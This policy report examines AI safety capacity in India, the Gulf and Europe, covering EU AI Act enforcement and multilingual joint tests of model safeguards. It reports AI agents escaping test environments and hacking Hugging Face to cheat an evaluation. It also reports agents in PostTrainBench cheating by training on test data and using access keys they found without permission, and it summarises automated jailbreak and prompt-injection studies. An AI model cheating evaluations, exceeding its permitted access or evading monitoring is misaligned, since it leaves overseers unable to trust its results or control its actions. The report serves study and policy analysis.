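Under the guidelines, regulators should prioritize "real and present harm" and threats to life and livelihood. IT ministry sources gave another reason in September 2026, when asked whether India should slow down: "We are not at the frontier end of it". They said India wants models and applications that work for its people, and that the worrying problems come from frontier models built elsewhere.

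Access to AI is the other priority. At a United Nations meeting in July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior minister in India's foreign ministry, said that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

A country with very little money for AI safety should probably spend it on tests that others won't do. India gains little by repeating a British test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but other countries are unlikely to test for caste bias in Marathi.

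The ministry's argument is about who builds frontier models, but many more people are at risk from them. India has more than 900 million internet users. A criminal can use a foreign open-weight model to attack an Indian bank whether or not India develops such models. India may be unusually exposed because hundreds of millions of people depend on the same national identity and payment systems, and the government plans to connect AI to those systems.

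Indian officials seem to accept part of this. Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons for proper guardrails. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The frontier work that delayed India's rules was being done in other countries.

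A country that relies on others for frontier tests also needs them to share the results, which they are less certain to do if it is outside the Network. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, it will inherit other people's definition of AI safety.

India could afford to do both kinds of work. Ten times the current safety budget would be only 2% of the mission's total. The Japanese test suggests that testing how well an open-weight model writes attack code requires a few skilled people far more than a large computer. Hiring those people would let India find out cheaply how much of the frontier risk applies to it.

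### The Gulf: plenty of chips

The Gulf states have plenty of money for AI. The UAE's main AI organisations are all in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a technology group that builds data centres and models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory, has released the open-weight Falcon models since 2023. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) specialises in AI research.

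In Saudi Arabia, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) sets policy and started the Arabic language model ALLaM. Humain, a company that the country's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, now develops ALLaM and builds data centres. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) is the leading research university. Because SDAIA wrote the country's AI guidance and also developed a model, an independent tester would have to be elsewhere, perhaps at KAUST.

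In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Either purchase would include about as many chips as India's entire public computing scheme, and some of the chips in India's scheme are older and weaker.

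None of this is evidence of safety research, because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run tests. The evidence has to come from published work, and MBZUAI has the most visible record. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024), by Ashraf, Wang and colleagues at the university, presents 5,799 questions adapted to the Arab world. Some ask for something harmful directly and some indirectly. Others are harmless but contain sensitive words, to test whether a model refuses too much.

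The researchers scored the answers from two viewpoints, a government's and an opposition's. An answer that criticises a ruler might fail on the first and pass on the second. This is a good method because it shows how much a "safety" score depends on who is judging. China's filing test settles that question in the state's favour. The five models in the study differed substantially. Like *KoBBQ* and *RabakBench*, though, the dataset doesn't test for dangerous abilities.

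### G42's framework

G42 promised a frontier safety framework at the Seoul summit and published it in February 2025. It is one of six companies whose written policies contain all nine elements that METR looked for, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's policy contains five.

The framework covers two risk areas:

- **Biological threats.** A model crosses the threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.
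- **Offensive cybersecurity.** G42 describes the concern as a model that enables automated cyberattacks.

G42's framework currently has no threshold for loss of control, though the company may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation to it. Naver's policy is otherwise thinner, but it includes loss of control as one of its two dangers.

The biological threshold is specific enough to test. Researchers could give novices a model and see how far they get with a harmless substitute for a dangerous procedure. The general definition is much looser, covering any model that "could facilitate" biological or cyber threats. Almost any competent model could do that to some degree, so much depends on who decides whether a model meets the definition.

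G42 promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, with levels of protection for deployment and for the security of the model's parameters. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the framework provides for halting deployment or development. A governance board oversees compliance and responds to incidents. G42 names four members, all of whom hold posts in the company: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. Outside scrutiny would have to come from the annual external reviews and the public transparency report that G42 also promised. The first review was due by about February 2026.

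A good test of the framework is whether G42 has applied it to a model that people can use. One candidate is K2 Think, a reasoning model that MBZUAI and G42 built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and released in September 2025. Its technical report includes safety tests, which is more than most Chinese releases offer. They cover refusal of dangerous requests, safe behaviour over long conversations, data protection and resistance to attempts to bypass the safeguards. These tests are useful, but they are weak evidence that G42 has used its framework, because they measure safeguards and the framework's thresholds concern abilities. A published result for each threshold, with the method and the name of the outside reviewer, would be much stronger evidence.

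### What the chip deals require

The United States has more influence over AI in the Gulf than any safety institute does, because it can refuse to sell AI chips. So far it has used this influence mainly to protect the chips. In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised stronger measures to keep American technology from being diverted to other countries. The November approvals required G42 and Humain to meet strict security and reporting conditions. The full terms are not public, but neither announcement included a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities.

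In an earlier deal, from April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the companies gave both governments binding assurances about the "responsible" development of AI as well as its security. Those terms are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether "responsible" development requires an evaluation or only a set of principles.

Security conditions help somewhat with safety. Keeping thieves out of a data centre protects model weights as well as chips, and a criminal with stolen weights could run a model without its safeguards. Reports on who is using the chips could also reveal a large training run. But a developer can still train a dangerous model in a perfectly guarded data centre and then publish the weights.

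How much this matters depends on what the chips are used for. If most of them run American models for customers in the region, the developers will already have tested those models. The gap is in testing models that Gulf organisations train or alter themselves, such as Falcon, ALLaM and K2 Think. The US government could close it by requiring an independent test of any sufficiently capable model trained on exported chips. Gulf governments might object to a stricter rule than American developers face at home, and could threaten to buy from China instead. That threat is limited for now, because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's.

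## What capacity does continental Europe have?

The European Union has influence over AI companies because they want to sell to its market of about 450 million people. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about the largest general-purpose models sold there, and access to them, wherever the developer is based. The UK AISI has no such power, but it is better staffed than the Commission unit that checks these models, which had only about 40 people in September 2026.

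### Which models the law covers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model in the Korean example would be just below the Act's threshold.

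A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the category because of its abilities or its number of users, so one that was unusually good at cyberattacks could be included.

Developers in this category must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists five kinds of risk: disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; AI that people can no longer control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and damage to basic rights. China's compulsory filing test has no category for the most dangerous of these risks.

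Two delays to the EU AI Act change little for new frontier models. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It did not change the rules for general-purpose models.

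### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in a few lines. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025, turns them into procedures. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. A company that follows the safety and security chapter:

1. writes a framework that says how much risk it will accept;
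2. identifies the systemic risks of its model, always including weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation;
3. tests the model with enough effort to bring out its full ability, and normally brings in independent evaluators too;
4. adds safeguards, secures the model's parameters and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable;
5. sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on the model around the time of release;
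6. reports serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

A loophole in the Code lets a company do without outside evaluators if it shows that its model is similar to one already found safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer had signed. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed.

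The reports go to the AI Office rather than the public. Signatories promise to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code could therefore work well even if governments elsewhere, such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, learn nothing from it about the models their citizens use.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

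| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers from a developer | Several rounds of requests |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, with access to its source code if needed, or appoint experts to do so | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Ask for risks to be reduced, or for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | None announced |
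| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The Commission prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers for when those aren't enough, but it soon used them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies.

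Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office more specific questions to ask. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, as Stan (2026) describes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

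By late November the Commission was asking for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

An institute without legal powers could ask these useful questions but not require answers. The Commission has threatened to go further. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

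Hands-on testing may have started too. Levy's *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI in September. Anthropic had already offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the new powers began, so any such testing may result more from goodwill than from the law.

### The gap before release

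The summer's incidents also exposed a weakness in the Act, because both happened while the companies were testing their models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the exemption covers a test that ends with an attack on another company. Article 55 suggests that it doesn't, because developers must assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, so the company seems to have thought the law might apply.

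The same exemption limits pre-deployment access. The AI Office can demand access to a model once it is on sale in the EU, but it has no clear right to test one that isn't, so a developer can probably refuse to let European testers use an unreleased model. The EU may therefore depend on goodwill nearly as much as Britain does for the kind of access Britain lost in September 2026.

### About 40 people and €9 million

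Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan counted 36 people in the unit in late July. The Commission was adding 38 people to the Office at the time, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), but the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 in late September.

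That is more people than Japan's institute has, but well under half the number of technical staff at the UK AISI. The comparison overstates the AI Office's research capacity, because its staff also have to read developers' reports, investigate incidents and build cases that would survive a challenge in court.

Hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that when the Office had just over 125 staff, it planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The total Virkkunen gave later suggests it fell short. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

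The Office has bought some of the missing expertise. It offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help, including €1.8 million for weapons risks, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The total equals roughly six weeks of the UK AISI's budget, but excludes the Office's own salaries.

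FAR.AI, a non-profit in California, leads the group that won the weapons contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says it will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio, an American organisation that will build the biological tests, already had a similar contract from the US centre (SecureBio, 2026). The other members include the French organisation SaferAI and the British organisation GovAI. The consultancy Technopolis won the contract for "sociotechnical" risks (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*).

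Contracting specialists is quicker than training them, and using an American supplier doesn't make a biology test worse. If SecureBio builds tests for both the Commission and the US government, the results should also be easier to compare. But when the contracts end, much of the expertise will remain outside the Commission, and a good part of it outside Europe.

The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model, which gives the Office grounds for an evaluation. But its members are part-time advisers and can't replace permanent testers.

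### France and Germany build their own institutes

In early 2025, France set up INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and keeping it secure. Like China's CnAISDA, it is a coalition of existing bodies, but its members do technical work for the government. They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of data specialists that helps regulators. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps run it.

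INESIA's members can test a model without waiting for a new laboratory. Few of the results are public so far. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reports that the institute published its first work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch. The institute's budget and staff numbers are unclear.

Germany started later. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, DE-AISI, and the government announced its launch on 31 August. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reports that the institute is starting in Berlin. But Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken also want to host the permanent institute, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). Wählisch considers the location far less important than settling what happens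 when researchers discover a serious risk.

For now, DE-AISI consists of teams at the federal cybersecurity office, which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which covers safety. It will not be a regulator. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that separating it from regulators could make developers more willing to cooperate. Its current position is awkward because both host agencies regulate companies. Pralle, Frei and colleagues suggest making it a state-owned limited company, partly to give it more freedom over pay.

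National institutes could take on some of the AI Office's testing, and developers may speak more openly to a body that can't fine them. But Paris, Berlin and Brussels may all try to hire the same few specialists. It would make sense for each to concentrate on different risks, but the German institute's scope is still unsettled.

### Universities, ELLIS and independent groups

Europe has plenty of researchers these bodies could recruit. Germany, France and Italy are among the ten countries with the most AI safety articles, by the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad count. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That is 50% more than the value of the AI Office's contracts for outside help, but it pays for research rather than checks on particular products.

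ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning laboratories, has institutes in several countries, including Germany and Spain. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), from the University of Stuttgart and ELLIS Alicante, tested whether AI could do the work of a human attacker. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, they instructed four reasoning models to persuade nine other models to answer 70 harmful requests, without further human guidance. The attacking models succeeded on 97% of the requests.

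That percentage equals 68 of the 70 requests, so it appears to count a request as a success if any attacker got any target to answer it. A typical attempt was much less likely to work. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 90% of the requests, compared with about 3% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Although the results are bad news, they also offer a benefit to a small institute, since automated attackers could do much of its red-teaming cheaply.

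A team based mainly in Tübingen, home of another ELLIS institute, studied whether AI agents can train other models. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave each agent ten hours and one Nvidia H100 chip to improve a small, partly trained model. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the original developers' finished versions. On one narrower task, an agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version.

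Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using, without permission, access keys they had found. The scores are for agents from around the start of 2026 and will have risen since. The finding about cheating will probably stay relevant for longer, because a more capable agent may just be better at hiding it.

Independent groups such as SaferAI and CeSIA, both in Paris, work closer to policy. Continental Europe has no independent tester as prominent as METR in the United States, which may be why the Commission gave an American organisation its weapons contract.

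### Can a small office use a strong law?

The argument for relying on the law is that regulators can use it to get evidence they could not buy. Any institute can test a public model, as Japan's did with GLM-5.3, but no budget would have entitled that institute to OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission can demand those records, interview staff and fine the company for misleading answers. The law also moves costs to developers, who have to run the tests and, under the Code, normally bring in outside evaluators, so a small office could spend its time checking the work.

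However, checking takes nearly as much skill as testing. The misleading first score in Japan's test of GLM-5.3 shows why. If a developer had sent the AI Office that score in a report, someone there would have needed to find it suspicious, ask for the logs and understand them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, European safety groups observe that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results.

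The second argument is stronger at the moment, but it is a reason to hire people rather than to give up the law, which gives the Commission powers that Britain could not get by spending more. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, the 120 needed to reach Pour Demain's figure would cost €18 million a year, about a quarter of the UK AISI's budget.

Even with more specialists, the Commission might not be willing to act. Ursula von der Leyen, its president, and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm, according to the New York Times article. Large EU fines have already angered President Trump. Recalling a model would also hurt European companies that had built products on it, so developers may doubt that the Commission would ever order a recall. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and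 an ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was weaker than he wanted.

### Mistral, the developer at home

The foreign-policy problems do not apply to Mistral, the leading European developer. It is based in Paris and signed the Code, and no foreign government can order it to withhold a model from European testers. If EU law produces good public evidence about any model's safety, it should do so for Mistral's.

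Mistral has so far published little safety research. It promised a frontier safety framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but it is not on METR's December 2025 list of 12 companies with such policies. Its launch announcements have mostly been about performance, price and languages. Some of the most specific safety results on its models come from outsiders. In its *Multimodal Safety Report* (2025), the American security company Enkrypt AI found that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times as likely as leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Enkrypt AI sells protection against such problems, so it has an interest in finding them, but Mistral could respond by publishing its own results.

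In late October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Whether it has published any tests of the model for dangerous abilities is unclear, and so is whether the Act's strictest rules apply. Models of this size often use only a fraction of their parameters at each step, and the estimate of training compute counts only that fraction. If Mistral trained Large 4 on 20 trillion tokens, the model would cross the EU's threshold only if it used more than about 83 billion parameters at a time:

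6 × (83 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (20 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The previous model, Large 3, used 41 billion. Europe's biggest open-weight model could therefore fall outside the systemic-risk category unless the Commission added it. The Commission might be reluctant, since the EU also wants European companies to catch up with American and Chinese ones. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for lighter rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect companies like Mistral.

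OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, published in 2025, is an example of a more informative release. Before publishing it, OpenAI trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the results by its own standards, without outside oversight. The AI Office could improve on that by asking Mistral to run the same test on Large 4, having its own contractors check the result, and publishing as much as is safe.

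## Do test results hold across languages and institutes?

If test results hold everywhere, a government in Nairobi or Paris can rely on a good test done in London. The best evidence on whether they do comes from three joint tests that members of the Network ran between October 2024 and July 2025. The models' safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. The scores were also less reliable in some languages than in others, because the testers used model judges (language models that grade other models' answers), whose error rates varied with the language.

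### From a pilot to agents

| Test | Led by | Models | Languages | Tasks | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one benchmark | Three public benchmarks of ability | Software, against known answers |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Up to 699 questions per language | People and one model judge |
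| Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore | One closed, one open-weight, both unnamed | 9 | 156 per language | People and two model judges |
| Agents: cyberattacks, July 2025 | UK | Two open-weight, both unnamed | – | 119 | Software that checks for a hidden code |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used the pilot to learn how to run a test together, and cared little about the scores. Two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. Experts from the three institutes met weekly and recorded their choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute ran the 14-language benchmark, on which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. That benchmark tested the model's ability, so the result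 does not show whether safeguards also get worse outside English.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second test addressed that question. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that institutes or government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The test covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The published results label the two models A and B but don't show which is which.

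Of the 699 questions, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, for example by getting it to reveal a password. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. A third model graded the answers, and people at each institute also graded the answers in one to three languages. Where a person and the grading model disagreed, the person's grade counted.

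People accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers on average and 73.7% of Model B's. Every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of English, which sounds reassuring, but the averages hide larger differences:

- **French:** the overall gap was about one point. Both models were 8 to 10 points worse in French at resisting tricks, and 6 to 8 points better on one set of questions about private information.
- **Japanese:** tricks worked on one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. On the other model they worked 33% of the time, compared with 23%.
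- **Korean:** there were 127 tricks that worked in only one of the two languages. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the top-scoring language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

A common failure in several languages was to warn the user and then help anyway. When asked in French how to remove a security tag from a shirt, one model explained that this could be illegal and then suggested methods. In Telugu, many answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant. One model also answered more than 75% of the Telugu questions in English, so its Telugu score mostly measures its answers in English.

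### Agents that fail safely, or just fail

The third exercise tested agents, and the United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers both parts of the exercise. For the part on leaks and fraud, the testers dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. They translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, such as a file reader or a payment service. The tools were simulated so that nothing an agent did could hurt anyone.

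In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and a safe agent would refuse. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to steal data or money, which the agent should have ignored. The remaining tasks were harmless requests that could easily go wrong. For example, the user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password.

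The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller model passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. These rates are far below those in the multilingual test, though the models and tasks were different.

The pass rate measures both safety and skill. An agent failed a harmless task if it couldn't use the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. A lack of skill could also make an agent look safe. Canada's institute, which graded the Farsi results, found that hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, probably because the agents were worse at following them. Agents that attempted something harmful in Farsi often completed only part of it. The graders expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If they are right, a good safety score in a language that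 a model barely understands will soon be out of date.

In June 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes published a follow-up on accidental leaks, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). It tests agents on 12 routine jobs, such as setting up a new employee, and combines scenarios and scoring methods from both institutes.

### Why two testers get different answers

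Translation can change the meaning of a test prompt. One English prompt was a request to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which is much more innocent. In tests of agents, a name in the task must also match the name in the tool. If a translator changes only one, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to safety.

A well-translated test question may still not suit local laws or services. One question in the multilingual test involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian grader pointed out that the poem is out of copyright in Canada, so a model could supply it there without infringing copyright. For the Hindi agent tasks, the testers replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with India's Airtel Money. Changes like this make a test more realistic, but they also mean that a difference in scores could come from the tasks as well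 as the language.

Graders also judge similar answers differently. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the French grader thought the details would help someone do it and the English grader didn't. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they looked again. But grader disagreement was a minor cause of the differences between languages. In more than 80% of the cases where grades differed between English and another language, the model had given a different answer.

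The cyber part was mainly about test settings. The UK AISI, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office gave agents hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Intercode and the harder Cybench, and changed one setting at a time to see its effect. Colleagues from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

| What the testers changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| The wording of the instructions | None clear |
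| Removing one of the agent's tools | None clear, as agents usually found another way |
| More randomness in the model's output | Large drop for one model, little change for the other |
| Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens | Almost none |
| More attempts at each task | A steadier average, up to about five attempts |

Institutes don't have to agree on every setting before they compare results. For example, they should tune randomness separately for each model. One model's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest randomness settings.

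Doubling the number of tokens did not improve one model's results on Cybench, even though it had hit the token limit in 81% of its failed attempts, because it was repeating itself. But agents from 2026 make better use of a high token limit, so a limit that was generous in 2025 could now hide a dangerous ability.

Faults in a test can make a model look weaker than it is. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, but the search suggests that the scores understated what both models could do.

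Finally, chance affects results more than most published scores show. On 57% of the Intercode puzzles, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The same was true of the other model on 49%. The tests on leaks and fraud used a single run. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. The larger model's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian analysis but 60% in the French one. The French team may have left out tasks that nobody could grade, since excluding eight such tasks would produce this difference.

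### When the judge makes the mistakes

Institutes use model judges because people can't read every answer. In the multilingual test, the judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay. The two judges in the agent test did worse. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The highest rates were mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

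Testers can't reliably predict which languages will have poor results. Japanese had the worst result in the first of these tests despite having plenty of training data, while Kiswahili went from one of the best results to one of the worst. Judges were usually too lenient, often because they accepted harmful answers that began with a warning. But both judges were too strict in Mandarin in the agent test, so adjusting every score in the same direction wouldn't fix the problem.

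The accuracy of newer judges also varies by language. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compares three of them, including GPT-6.1, whose accuracy was 60.3% for German and 92.9% for Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters. Jev scored about 15 points higher than GPT-6.1 in Indian English but slightly lower in American English. Harder questions in some languages may explain some of the variation, but an institute can't choose a judge on its English results alone.

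This can distort a comparison between languages. For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in each of two languages, and 10% of the answers in each language are unsafe. The judge is good in the first language but poor in the second.

| Invented example | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe answers the judge catches | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
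| Safe answers it wrongly flags | 18 (2% of 900) | 90 (10% of 900) |
| Total flagged | 108 | 160 |
| Measured unsafe rate | 10.8% | 16% |

The model seems about 50% more dangerous in the second language, although it is equally safe in both. The judge's two kinds of error partly cancel out, so a score can also look right by chance.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards. Let *p* be the true unsafe rate, *m* the measured rate, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

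*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for the true rate gives:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For the second language, this is (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. The formula works only if the judge flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones. When *s* and *f* are close together, a small error in either changes the result a lot.

The only way to learn *s* and *f* is to have people grade a sample of the same answers, separately for each language. Using the first language's error rates for the second would give (0.16 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 16%, which corrects almost nothing.

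Testers can also use human grades to tell when a judge isn't worth using. Suppose people grade 200 random answers in each language and find 10% unsafe, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Testers can add the judge's grades for thousands of other answers and adjust them by the average difference between the judge's and people's grades in the sample, a method called prediction-powered inference. In the first language, this would cut the margin to about two points. In the second, the judge makes so many mistakes that the margin wouldn't shrink.

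The real Japanese results are worse than the invented ones. On one set of 400 questions, people found 81 unsafe answers from the first model and 30 from the second. The judge caught 41 of the first model's and 11 of the second's, with no false alarms. By the judge's grades, about 10% of the first model's answers and 3% of the second's were unsafe, compared with about 20% and 7.5% by the human grades. The judge may also have caught a smaller share for the second model, though 30 unsafe answers are too few to be sure. Testers should therefore check a sample for each model as well as each language.

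Even these figures may overstate how well the judge performed, because the human graders could see its verdicts, which may have influenced their own. In the agent test, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet.

### Does safety training in English protect everyone?

Safeguards trained mainly in English may work less well in other languages. The joint tests are consistent with this, but they can't show the cause because they compared finished models, not training methods. The gap between English and other languages was small for ordinary harmful questions and often large for deliberate attempts to trick the model. So an ordinary user in Tokyo or Seoul was almost as well protected as one in London, but someone trying to misuse the model could gain a lot by switching languages.

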